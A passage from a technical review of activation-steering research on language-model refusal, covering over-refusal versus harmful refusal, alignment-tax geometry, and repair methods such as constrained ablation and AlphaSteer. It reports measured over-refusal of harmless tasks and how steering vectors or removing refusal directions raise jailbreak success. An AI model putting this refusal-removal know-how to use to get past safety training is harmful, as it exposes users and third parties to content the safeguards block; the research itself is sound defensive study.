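The toy model in which refusal is the sum of two coordinates reproduces this pattern. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the sum. Projecting out (1, 0) sets the first coordinate to zero but leaves the second, so the model can still refuse. Projecting out the mixture (1, 1) makes the sum zero for every activation; for example, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows that several directions can each induce a behaviour without being necessary for it, even when removing another direction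 switches the behaviour off.

### Over-refusal and harmful refusal

The overlap that matters most for the trade-off between safety and usefulness is between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal). If a model uses the same internal route for both, reducing over-refusal with a fixed vector will also make the model less safe. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that the routes differ.

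Researchers studied over-refusal in everyday language tasks, where a model might refuse to translate a sentence, or to label its sentiment, because the sentence mentions something dangerous. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by task. The silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones, peaked at 0.45 when prompts were grouped by task, but at only 0.17 when prompts within each task were grouped by whether the model refused. The activations for a wrongly refused translation request were therefore close to those for answered ones, and the small shift between refused and answered requests pointed in different directions for different tasks.

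Harmful refusals were more uniform across tasks than over-refusals. In Llama, one direction captured 80% of the variation among the tasks' harmful-refusal directions, but only 47% among their over-refusal directions. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17.

Removing the harmful-refusal direction nevertheless had a large effect on both behaviours:

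| Method | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55% | 65% |
| Removing the harmful-refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
| Steering by task | 0% | 30% |

At a cosine of 0.41, the transfer was 30 points, two thirds as large as the intended effect of 45 points. The task-specific method, from earlier work by the same group, eliminated over-refusal but also reduced refusals of harmful requests by 35 points, so using knowledge of the task didn't completely separate the two behaviours. These figures come from a small test, since the original five-task dataset has only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks.

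The evidence that over-refusal and harmful refusal have separate routes is weaker in models other than Llama. Maskey and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks and found that one direction captured 75% of the variation in over-refusal in Qwen2.5 7B and 67% in Gemma 3 4B, 4 and 6 points less than for harmful refusal. The cosine between the average directions for the two behaviours was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma. Both directions are measured from the same average of answered harmless prompts, which tends to raise the cosine, but 0.90 is well above the value expected from the triangle argument. The researchers describe their conclusion about over-refusal as established for Llama and weaker elsewhere. A developer may therefore be able to reduce over-refusal with less effect on harmful refusal in Llama than in Gemma.

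They also trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of refusal using the activations. It was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer onwards, but this may not show that the two kinds are represented separately. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and used different wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier may have detected only the wording.

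### How many dimensions control refusal

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Control should improve as directions are added up to that number and change little beyond it. A steered answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent.

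They compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. In safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request because of its training. In what they call general refusal, the model follows an instruction to refuse everything, even a request to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

One dimension was enough for safety refusal in both models, but the direction wasn't unique. Different methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. These results agree with the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found, and with the finding that distinct vectors can all induce refusal.

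Removing even five dimensions did not work for general refusal. In Llama, it hardly reduced refusals. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent, which suggests that the subspace overlapped with directions the model needs for writing. Removing the safety-refusal subspace also did little to stop general refusals. Two refusals can therefore have nearly the same wording but depend on largely different internal directions.

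The result for general refusal shows only that the subspaces Wang and colleagues found were insufficient. They made the safety refusal vectors from activations at the end of the request, just before the model answers, but the general refusal vectors from activations at the end of a completed answer. The second method may capture the features of a written refusal and miss what causes the model to refuse. A better method might need fewer dimensions.

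Even when one direction dominates, others can affect it. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how activations in Llama 3 8B shifted during safety training. They found one dominant direction that governed refusal, and smaller directions that could strengthen or weaken it. The smaller directions represented things like role-play and hypothetical stories, which are common ingredients of jailbreaks. They are at right angles to the dominant direction (a cosine of zero) at the layer where the researchers separate them, but they still influence refusal because later layers combine them.

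When a model reasons in writing before it answers, steering can also act through the written reasoning, which the activations at one layer don't capture. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was left in place, 70% when there was no reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning while steered. With steering switched off, the new reasoning alone kept 48% of that last effect, so steering had worked partly by changing the text. Two behaviours in such a model could therefore affect each other through what the model writes, even if their directions didn't overlap.

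### Side effects without a shared direction

A side effect on safety doesn't prove that the steering vector shares a direction with refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding a random direction can raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. They also found that autoencoder features that weakened refusal had cosines near zero with a known refusal direction. Steering in almost any direction may disturb the computation that leads to a refusal.

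To attribute a side effect to a shared direction, researchers need to show that it differs from the general disturbance caused by adding a vector to the model's activations. The most direct way is to compare it with the effects of random vectors of the same length. The individual results matter as well as the average, because equal increases and decreases in a score average out to zero.

Reversing the vector is another check. If a vector weakens refusal because it points away from the refusal direction, the opposite vector should strengthen refusal. Reversing a vector that merely disturbs the model would not be expected to have this opposite effect. In the jailbreak study, reversing the trait vectors approximately reversed their effects on attack success, and some traits lowered it by up to 50 points. Together with the correlation with cosine, this makes general disturbance an unlikely explanation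 for most of the study's results. It remains a plausible explanation for isolated side effects of a few percentage points, such as many that Raj measured.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If the geometry of a model's features revealed which ones would cause side effects when used for steering, developers could discard bad candidates without running thousands of tests. Duan tested this idea on 300 autoencoder features in each of four models, adding each feature's direction to the activations at a strength of 1 and counting how many features in a later layer moved by more than a threshold. Duan then tried to predict that count for held-out features with a statistical model that used only information available before steering.

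Some predictors described the feature's geometry, including how crowded its direction was, measured by its cosines with its nearest neighbours. Others covered how often the feature was active, which other features were active at the same time, and how strongly its direction affected the next-token scores. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual counts.

| Model | Geometry only | All predictors except activation strength |
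|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The predictions are useful but far from exact, and geometry alone predicted almost nothing in Pythia. The best single predictor was crowding for GPT-2 but the effect on next-token scores for Pythia and Llama. A rule that works for one model may fail for another, so a developer would need to measure some side effects in each new model to fit the predictor.

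Duan also checked whether the predictions help in choosing features. In Llama, the features with the best predicted scores disturbed 26% fewer later features, relative to the size of their effect on the output, than those with the worst. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia. Duan measured these side effects as changes in internal features on Wikipedia text and didn't measure jailbreaks, over-refusal or exam scores, so it is unknown whether a feature that disturbs few others is also safer for users.

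In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used similar geometry to predict how strongly a feature must be steered. For each feature, they found the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Features in crowded neighbourhoods needed less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was as strong as −0.546 in Gemma 2 9B, but no stronger than −0.266 in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a random easily steered feature and a random difficult one, the predictor ranked the easy one higher 61% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

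Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between features. Adding a feature's direction at strength s also shifts a neighbouring feature by about s times the cosine between their directions. Less strength is therefore enough when the neighbours also promote refusal. The same overlap could cause side effects when the neighbours do something else. Duan found that crowded features in GPT-2 did disturb more of the later features.

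Crowding could therefore improve or worsen the trade-off. Steering a crowded feature may cause more side effects at a given strength but need less strength to increase refusals by the same amount, and the two effects could cancel out. Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work, and Duan didn't measure refusal. Measuring both refusals and side effects on the same features would show whether steering crowded features reduces usefulness more for each gain in safety.

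## How the angle between directions limits the trade-off

When a shift in a model's activations makes it safer but less capable, a developer can change the shift's direction to keep more capability and give up some safety. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) derived the best possible trade-off between the two from the angle between a safety direction and a capability direction. The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when its developers make it safer. Young wrote about safety training, which also shifts activations, but the theory fits steering at least as well because steering adds one known vector.

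### Deriving the frontier

The theory uses two directions of length 1 at the same layer. Moving an activation along the safety direction v makes the model safer. The capability direction c is the gradient of a capability score. The angle between them is a. Each effect of a shift is a dot product:

safety gain S = v · shift

capability change C = c · shift

The shift's length can be at most B. The frontier formula gives the largest S for each value of C, and it takes four steps to derive:

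1. Any part of the shift at right angles to both v and c changes neither score but uses up length. The best shift therefore lies in the plane that contains v and c.
2. Choose axes in that plane so that c = (1, 0) and v = (cos a, sin a).
3. For a shift (x, y), the capability change is C = x and the safety gain is S = x cos a + y sin a.
4. Fixing C fixes x, and the length limit then allows y to be at most √(B² − C²). Because sin a is never negative, the largest y gives the most safety.

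The result is

S = C cos a + sin a × √(B² − C²)

The table uses B = 1 and a = 120°, so cos a = −0.5 and sin a ≈ 0.87. It compares the best shift with the simpler option of adding v at a lower strength.

| Capability change | Best safety gain | Safety gain from v alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| −0.10 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| +0.25 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| +0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |

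Steering along v at full strength gives the maximum safety gain of 1 and reduces capability by 0.5. Halving the strength halves both the gain and the loss. Steering at full strength in a direction tilted about 15 degrees away from v also reduces capability by only 0.25, but it keeps 96% of the safety gain. Tilting by 30 degrees removes the capability loss and keeps 87% of the safety gain.

A strength curve can therefore lie far inside the frontier. In this example it is a straight line that starts at the unsteered model and meets the frontier only at full strength. A researcher who measured only this line would conclude that each unit of safety gained lowers capability by half a unit, although most of the safety can be gained without losing any capability. Young similarly writes that averaging a model's weights from before and after safety training, a common training method, traces a straight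 line inside the curved frontier and is good but not optimal.

The formula covers every C from −B to B, but only the part where C ≥ B cos a is strictly a Pareto frontier. At 120°, lowering capability by more than 0.5 also lowers safety.

The curve is part of an ellipse and bulges outward, so maximizing a weighted sum of the two scores could reach every point on it. But a dent like the one in the Gemma data wouldn't refute the theory, because converting a score from the theory's units to percentages can bend the curve, even though it preserves which settings dominate which.

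### The tax rate

Young summarises the overlap in one number, the tax rate. To compute it, you project the safety direction onto the subspace of capability directions and square the length of the projection. With a single capability, the tax rate is cos² a, or 0.25 at 120°. The largest safety gain that leaves all the measured capabilities unchanged is

free safety gain = B × √(1 − tax rate)

Mild overlap between the safety and capability directions only slightly limits how much safety a developer can gain without losing capability. With a cosine of −0.2 between the two directions, the tax rate is 0.04 and a developer can still get 98% of the maximum safety gain with no loss of capability.

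The tax rates of separate capabilities add up only if their directions are at right angles. Suppose v has a cosine of −0.5 with each of two mathematics tests, and the tests' directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. Each test alone has a tax rate of 0.25, but their joint rate is only 0.28 because the second test mostly measures the same ability as the first.

Young's description of the tax rate conflicts with the formula. At 0°, the formula reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together. The severe conflict is at 180°, where S = −C. The table gives the values for B = 1. Yet Young calls the trade-off "linear and unavoidable" at 0° in the introduction, and later treats angles near 0° as the hard case, where each gain in safety reduces capability by nearly the same amount.

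| Angle | Capability change at maximum safety | Free safety gain | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate is the same at 60° and 120°, although the safest shift raises capability in one case and lowers it in the other. A high tax rate means that safety can't change much without capability rising or falling too. Elsewhere in the paper, Young calls the case where capability rises a "negative tax". Young defines v as the direction of safety gains, but the wording about 0° would make sense if v instead pointed towards a dangerous ability that the developer wants to remove.

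Young's main practical proposal is to measure each task's tax rate before training to predict which abilities will suffer. The cosine's sign matters here because a ranking by tax rate would put an ability that improves next to one that deteriorates. Reporting the cosine itself would fix this. The prediction also requires the length of each capability's gradient, which Young's definition leaves out. If two tests have the same cosine with v but one score is three times as sensitive to shifts, that test will lose three times as many points.

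Losses differ greatly between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that after a form of preference training, accuracy fell by 0.55 points on an extraction task, 3.52 on a JSON task and 30.16 on a task called "router". These results are compatible with a separate tax rate for each task, but they measure accuracy losses from training, not angles between directions.

### Overlap that shrinks in larger models

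Young divides the overlap between safety and capability into two parts. Intrinsic overlap comes from the data and the tasks, and would remain in a model of unlimited width. Incidental overlap results from superposition, which prevents unrelated features from all being at right angles.

Young gives persuasive writing as an example of intrinsic overlap. Persuasive and manipulative writing both require modelling the reader's beliefs, choosing emotional framing and anticipating objections. If a model uses the same features for both, making the model wider won't separate them. Young makes a similar argument about advanced chemistry and knowing how to synthesise dangerous compounds.

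Incidental overlap is easier to calculate. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so in a space with d dimensions, its squared cosine with a random direction averages 1/d. For m capabilities whose directions are random relative to safety, the total is about m/d:

tax rate ≈ intrinsic part + m/d

With 100 such capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, the incidental part is 100/4,096 ≈ 0.024, give or take about 0.003, and the free safety gain is 99% of the maximum. Quadrupling the width to 16,384 dimensions reduces the incidental part to 0.006. A single capability with an intrinsic cosine of −0.5 adds 0.25 at any width.

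The incidental part shrinks only if the number of capabilities, m, grows more slowly than the width, d. If a model four times as wide has four times as many capabilities to protect, m/d stays the same.

Young proposes separating incidental from intrinsic overlap by measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models of different widths. A rate that falls with width would indicate incidental overlap, and a rate that levels off would indicate intrinsic overlap. The results would be hard to interpret. For one capability, the expected incidental rate in 4,096 dimensions is 0.00024, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.016, so small errors in the measured directions could hide the trend. Larger models also often have different training data from smaller ones, which could change the intrinsic part.

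The m/d rule also assumes random packing, and Young acknowledges that real models learn structured representations. The distinction between the two kinds of overlap could hold even if the rate is wrong. Young calls the intrinsic part "irreducible", and width can't remove it, but different training data might, because Young defines it through the structure of the data.

### When two safety aims conflict

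The same geometry applies to trade-offs between two safety aims, such as Young's example of harmlessness and helpfulness. These may conflict partly because reasoning ability supports one and undermines the other. If a developer holds reasoning fixed, that source of conflict disappears.

Let r be the cosine between the two aims, and p and q their cosines with the capability. Once the capability is fixed, only the parts of the two aims at right angles to it matter, and the cosine between those parts is

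effective cosine = (r − p × q) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

This is the formula for a partial correlation, which measures how two quantities relate after accounting for a third. If r = −0.2 and the cosines with reasoning are −0.6 for harmlessness and 0.6 for helpfulness, the effective cosine is (−0.2 + 0.36)/0.64 = 0.25, so the two aims go from mild conflict to mild agreement.

Here are the results of three shifts of length 1:

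| Shift | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmlessness, reasoning free to change | +1.00 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Most harmlessness, reasoning held fixed | +0.80 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Most helpfulness with harmlessness at +0.80, reasoning free to change | +0.80 | +0.43 | −0.19 |

With reasoning fixed, pursuing harmlessness no longer damages helpfulness, but the last row achieves the same harmlessness and more helpfulness by letting reasoning decline a little. A constraint only removes options, so it can't improve the best attainable combination of the two aims. Young finds an improvement because the theorem measures each gain as a share of the largest gain possible for that aim under the constraint, and the constraint lowers that maximum. The result is still useful to a developer who wants to protect reasoning anyway, or who is optimising one aim and wants to avoid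 harming the other.

Holding reasoning fixed can also turn a positive cosine between the two aims negative. If r = 0.2 and both aims have a cosine of 0.6 with reasoning, the effective cosine becomes −0.25. The original cosine was positive only because better reasoning helped both aims.

Fixing a capability can worsen the conflict when p and q have opposite signs, contrary to Young's claim that it always eases it. For example, with r = −0.8, p = 0.5 and q = −0.1, the effective cosine is −0.87, so the conflict gets worse. In the proof, Young divides r − p × q by a number below 1 and assumes that this makes it larger, which is true only if r − p × q is positive. It can be negative when the aims are strongly opposed.

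### A theory without experiments

Young's paper contains no experiments, but it shows that the theory can accommodate five earlier findings, such as the success of null-space methods, which keep training updates at right angles to capability directions. Young doesn't count these findings as evidence, because any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too. No direct test appears to have followed by early December 2026.

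A direct test would measure the gradients of a safety score and a capability score at one layer, use the formula to predict the frontier, and steer with the tilted shifts to see whether they produce the predicted combinations. Other researchers have measured correlations between cosines and side effects, but these are not direct tests. The researchers mostly compared the steering vectors of two behaviours, whereas Young's capability direction is a gradient, and none of them checked the shape of a frontier.

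The theory can still make a common argument precise, namely that if safety and capability share a direction, greater safety must cost capability. The argument needs four premises in addition to an angle above 90°:

1. Effects are linear, so doubling a shift doubles every effect and reversing it reverses every effect.
2. There is one fixed safety direction.
3. The shift is limited in size.
4. Every input gets the same shift.

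Any safety gain above B sin a therefore requires a loss of capability. At 180°, sin a is zero, so every safety gain requires such a loss. If a premise is false, the loss may be avoidable or have a different cause.

### Are the effects linear?

Calculus implies that any smooth score changes approximately linearly under a small enough shift, but this approximation may not hold for shifts large enough to be useful.

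Some theory supports linearity for the behaviour being steered. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives that a concept's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative, change linearly with steering strength. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from 50%, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability to 88%, and adding another 2 raises it only to 98%. However, the derivation assumes that concept directions are nearly at right angles, so it leaves out the overlap that could cause a trade-off.

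In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of the trade-off in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each question, they used one answer that expressed the target concept and one that expressed its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. Preference compares the probabilities of the two answers. Utility is based on their combined probability, so it falls if the model becomes more likely to write something else, including nonsense.

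Xu and colleagues found that preference log-odds rose roughly linearly at small steering strengths and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell whether they added the steering vector or subtracted it. Young's theory can't explain a drop in both directions, because it implies that if adding a vector lowers capability, subtracting it should raise capability by the same amount.

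Xu and colleagues favour one of Braun's explanations for side effects, which is that large shifts take activations outside their usual range. Their formula for utility assumes no direct overlap between the steering vector and a utility direction, and it usually accounted for more than 97% of the variation. The formula has eight adjustable numbers, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it seems. But the fit does show that a model can lose utility under steering even if the two directions are at right angles.

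*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a theoretical reason for the symmetry. In a simplified, perfectly trained model, the rise in prediction error at small strengths is

increase in error ≈ constant × strength²

A perfectly trained model has already minimised its average error, so no small shift can reduce it. Halving the steering strength cuts the damage to a quarter, compared with half in Young's theory. In measurements on a million tokens of web text, a range of real models showed the same U-shaped curve of error around zero steering strength. An average over general text could still hide gains in one ability and losses in another, so a particular skill may respond linearly even if the average doesn't.

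Two other results suggest that the size of a shift matters a lot, whatever its direction. Raj found that the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.819 with the size of the shift. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased from 1 to 20, while the intended trait grew stronger at first and then faded. The curves fitted in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) also rule out a response proportional to strength.

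Straight-line shifts may be the wrong kind of movement. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which a model did simple arithmetic with weekdays, such as finding the day four days after Monday. When the researchers moved its activations from one day to another in a straight line, the model's outputs strayed far from those it normally produces. The outputs changed smoothly and in order when the activations instead followed a curved surface fitted to them. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved paths help most where such a surface bends strongly. If the best path curves, the angle at its starting point can't determine the whole frontier.

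Suppose that, in the 120° example, general damage from every full-length shift lowers capability by an extra 0.3, whatever the shift's direction. To keep capability unchanged, the shift must now include a component of 0.3 along the capability direction, which reduces the safety gain from 0.87 to 0.68. The same damage would affect a shift at exactly 90°, where Young's formula predicts no capability loss.

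Young acknowledges that the theory describes only small changes to the original model, and suggests treating the predicted trade-off as a lower bound on the difficulty. This is reasonable if nonlinearity only adds damage. But if the capability loss levels off at higher steering strengths, or a curved path avoids it, the real trade-off could be better than the formula predicts.

### Is the shift limited in size?

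If the shift could be any length, a shift at right angles to the capability direction could improve safety without reducing capability, unless the safety and capability directions were exactly 180° apart. For a safety gain of 1, this shift needs a length of 1.15 when the directions are 120° apart, 2 at 150°, and about 5.8 at 170°.

In safety training, the limit comes from a penalty on changing the model's output probabilities too much. Steering has no such penalty, but some limit is unavoidable because large shifts eventually ruin the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that a sufficiently large steering vector makes the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. This happens because the model rescales its activations before producing output, so the vector outweighs everything else.

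It is less clear that length is the right thing to limit. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, instead measure a shift by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. For small shifts, this change is approximately

output change ≈ ½ × shiftᵀ G shift

G is a matrix computed from the model that measures how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Length is a good substitute only if G is nearly the same in every direction. In GPT-2 Small, G differed from the closest uniform matrix by more than 97% at every layer tested. A small share of the available directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, so two shifts of equal length can have very different effects on the output.

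Young allows for this by rescaling the coordinates so that equal lengths have equal effects, and notes that the frontier keeps the same form. But the angle changes, and so does the size of the trade-off. In the 120° example, if the output is nine times as sensitive, as measured by G, to movement at right angles to the capability direction as to movement along it, the effective angle becomes 150° and the free safety gain drops from 87% to 50% of the maximum. If the sensitivities are reversed, the effective angle is about 101° and the free gain is 98%. When the most sensitive directions lie at a slant to both axes, the angle can cross 90°, so that safety and capability directions that conflicted now agree. The ordinary cosine between two vectors is therefore not enough to calculate the trade-off.

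Wang and colleagues tested whether accounting for sensitivity reduces side effects. They steered three models towards grammatical changes, such as from "run" to "runs", and compared methods at the same amount of intended change. Their method recalculates the best shift for each context. For two alternatives, the table shows the unintended change in other tokens' probabilities as a median multiple of the change under their method.

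| Model | Contrastive activation addition | Same procedure, ignoring sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.22 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.77 | 2.45 |

The last column isolates the benefit of using G, because the rest of the procedure is the same. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers, and the benefit was no longer significant at the deepest layers tested. Verb endings are also much simpler than refusal, and the comparison is of token probabilities, not exam scores or jailbreak resistance.

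The size limit may also vary within a single answer. *In-Distribution Steering* calculates its maximum strength separately for each token, so Young's B would differ from token to token.

### One direction, and one shift for every input

In Gemma, 11 distinct vectors all induced refusal, which is evidence against a unique refusal direction. Raj also cautions that a direction that works needn't be the model's only representation of a behaviour. This alone doesn't refute the theory, because many different vectors can raise safety even if its gradient is unique. The premise fails in a more important way if the model can refuse through separate internal routes that reduce capability by different amounts. A developer could then choose the route that reduces capability least, and an angle measured for another route would overstate the loss.

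Several methods don't apply the same shift to every input. AlphaSteer's shift is close to zero for harmless prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength separately for each prompt and can switch steering off, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that two alternatives to uniform steering preserved coherence better as strength increased. Young's formula describes the average shift across inputs, which suits benchmark scores but not jailbreaks, where an attacker looks for the worst case. If harmful requests receive the full shift and exam questions receive none, exam scores need not fall even when the directions are at 180°.

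## Removing the shared part of a steering vector

When part of a steering vector damages safety, a developer can try to delete that part and steer with what remains. The simplest repair applies projection to the vector itself, once, before anyone uses it. If d is the harmful direction, with length 1, the repaired vector is

v′ = v − (v · d)d

In a toy model with two coordinates, a shift along the first strengthens a trait the developer wants, and a shift along the second weakens refusal. The steering vector (4, 3) does both. The harmful direction is (0, 1), but the developer may not know that. The table shows the result of removing from the vector either the harmful direction or one of two wrong guesses at it.

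| Direction removed | Vector afterwards | Gain in trait | Loss of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Removing the correct harmful direction from the steering vector keeps the whole trait and does not affect refusal. The guess (−0.6, 0.8) has a high cosine with the harmful direction, 0.8, but it is at right angles to the steering vector, so projecting it out changes nothing. The guess (0.8, 0.6) is parallel to the steering vector, so projecting it out deletes the entire vector.

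In a real model, a developer is likely to guess wrong about which direction to remove, because several directions affect refusal and the developer usually knows only one. In the jailbreak study of nine traits, removing the known direction left most of the change in attack success in place.

### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, treat the harmful direction as unknown and learn it. Their method, constrained ablation, starts from a random direction r of length 1. It removes r from the steering vector and stretches the result back to the original length:

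v* = (v − (v · r)r) × (length of v) / (length of v − (v · r)r)

It then computes three losses for the repaired vector v* and adjusts r to improve them.

The first loss measures lost refusal. It uses the first four tokens of the unsteered model's replies to harmful requests, and a short list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". If p is a word's probability without steering and q its probability with the repaired vector, then

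lost refusal = sum of p × log(p/q) over the refusal words

Lowering the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 0.55 to the loss, while raising it to 0.9 subtracts 0.09. Since the loss can go below zero, training rewards a vector that makes the model refuse more than it does without steering.

The second loss measures lost steering effect. On prompts that bring out the trait, it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens under the repaired and original vectors. The third loss uses the same list of refusal words to measure added over-refusal on 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Training minimises the first loss while keeping the other two within limits, using the self-adjusting weights of the Lagrangian form. Training each vector takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for the 7 and 8 billion parameter models.

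Li and Kasneci tested vectors for acceptance of correction, power-seeking and self-awareness as an AI, because models respond more to steering on these traits than on most others. They sent harmful requests in plain form and with six kinds of jailbreak, three of which they had kept out of training. The table gives attack success in percent at strength 1. "Worst" is the highest rate for any combination of trait and attack.

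| Version | Qwen2.5 7B, mean | worst | Qwen2.5 14B, mean | worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 13% of the increase in mean attack success on Qwen 7B, 15% on Llama and 45% on Qwen 14B. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. This removal also worked on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

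The repair was trained at strengths of 0.5 for the two smaller models and 0.25 for Qwen 14B, in both directions, and it also held up reasonably well at higher strengths. At strengths up to 1.5, attack success averaged over the three traits never rose more than 4.6 points above the unsteered level. Some individual results were weaker. With Llama at strength 1.5, the repaired vector for acceptance of correction still raised attack success by 12.5 points on one kind of jailbreak, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

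### Effect, over-refusal and capability after the repair

A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. The repaired vectors averaged 104.9% of the original vectors' effect on Qwen 7B, 112.6% on Llama and 87.6% on Qwen 14B. On Qwen 14B at positive strengths, where the original vectors caused the damage, the figure was only about 75%.

Li and Kasneci suggest that some figures exceed 100% because the harmful component was competing with the useful one. A simpler explanation is that what remains gets larger when the steering vector is stretched back to its original length after removing the shared part. If the learned direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector, this multiplies what remains by 1.15.

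Over-refusal hardly changed on ordinary instructions. On the alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, Llama refused 2.6 to 4.2 points more often with the repaired vectors than with the original vectors at strength 1. That put it back near its unsteered rate, because the original vectors had lowered over-refusal as well as safety. The repair countered both effects, as one would expect if refusals of harmful and harmless requests share part of their mechanism.

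The repair didn't restore lost capability. On GSM8K at strength 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's score by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the repaired vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2. Across MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and TriviaQA (a test of factual recall), the two versions usually differed by no more than a few points in either direction. The largest gap was on IFEval, where Qwen 7B scored 5.2 points lower with one repaired vector than with the original, both at strength −1.

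### Sending harmless activations to zero

Constrained ablation repairs vectors whose purpose has nothing to do with refusal. When the purpose is refusal itself, a developer can use *AlphaSteer*, which keeps the refusal vector whole and changes which activations receive it. It computes the shift with a matrix Δ:

x′ = x + strength × Δx

Ideally, Δx is zero for a harmless activation and equals the refusal vector for a harmful one.

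To get the zeros, the method collects activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H is the set of directions at right angles to every column. Let P be the matrix that projects onto this null space, so that PH = 0. If Δ has the form MP, then

ΔH = MPH = 0

whatever M contains. That leaves M free to be fitted to about 2,000 harmful prompts. If G holds their activations and R holds one copy of the refusal vector for each, M is the matrix that minimises

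‖MPG − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

The second term, weighted by α, discourages large entries that would overfit the sample. This is a standard regression problem with an exact solution. On Llama 3.1 8B, the whole procedure took 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for fine-tuning on the same amount of data.

Suppose every harmless activation sampled from a two-dimensional model has the form (x, 0). The null space is the second axis, and P turns (x, y) into (0, y). Let M turn (0, 1) into the refusal vector. The harmful activation (2, 1) then receives the full refusal vector, and the harmless activation (5, 0) receives nothing, whichever direction the refusal vector points. But a harmless activation unlike those in the sample, such as (2, 0.5), would receive half of the refusal vector.

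Activations from 14,000 varied prompts probably extend at least slightly along all of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, which would leave no exact null space. AlphaSteer therefore ranks the directions by how far the harmless activations extend along them and treats the lowest 60% as an approximate null space.

The table compares it with adding the same refusal vector to every activation. The second column is the average over seven kinds of jailbreak, none of which were used in fitting. All figures are percentages.

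| Version | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 45 | 81 |
| Refusal vector on everything | 100.0 | 4.0 | 37 | 65 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 46 | 84 |
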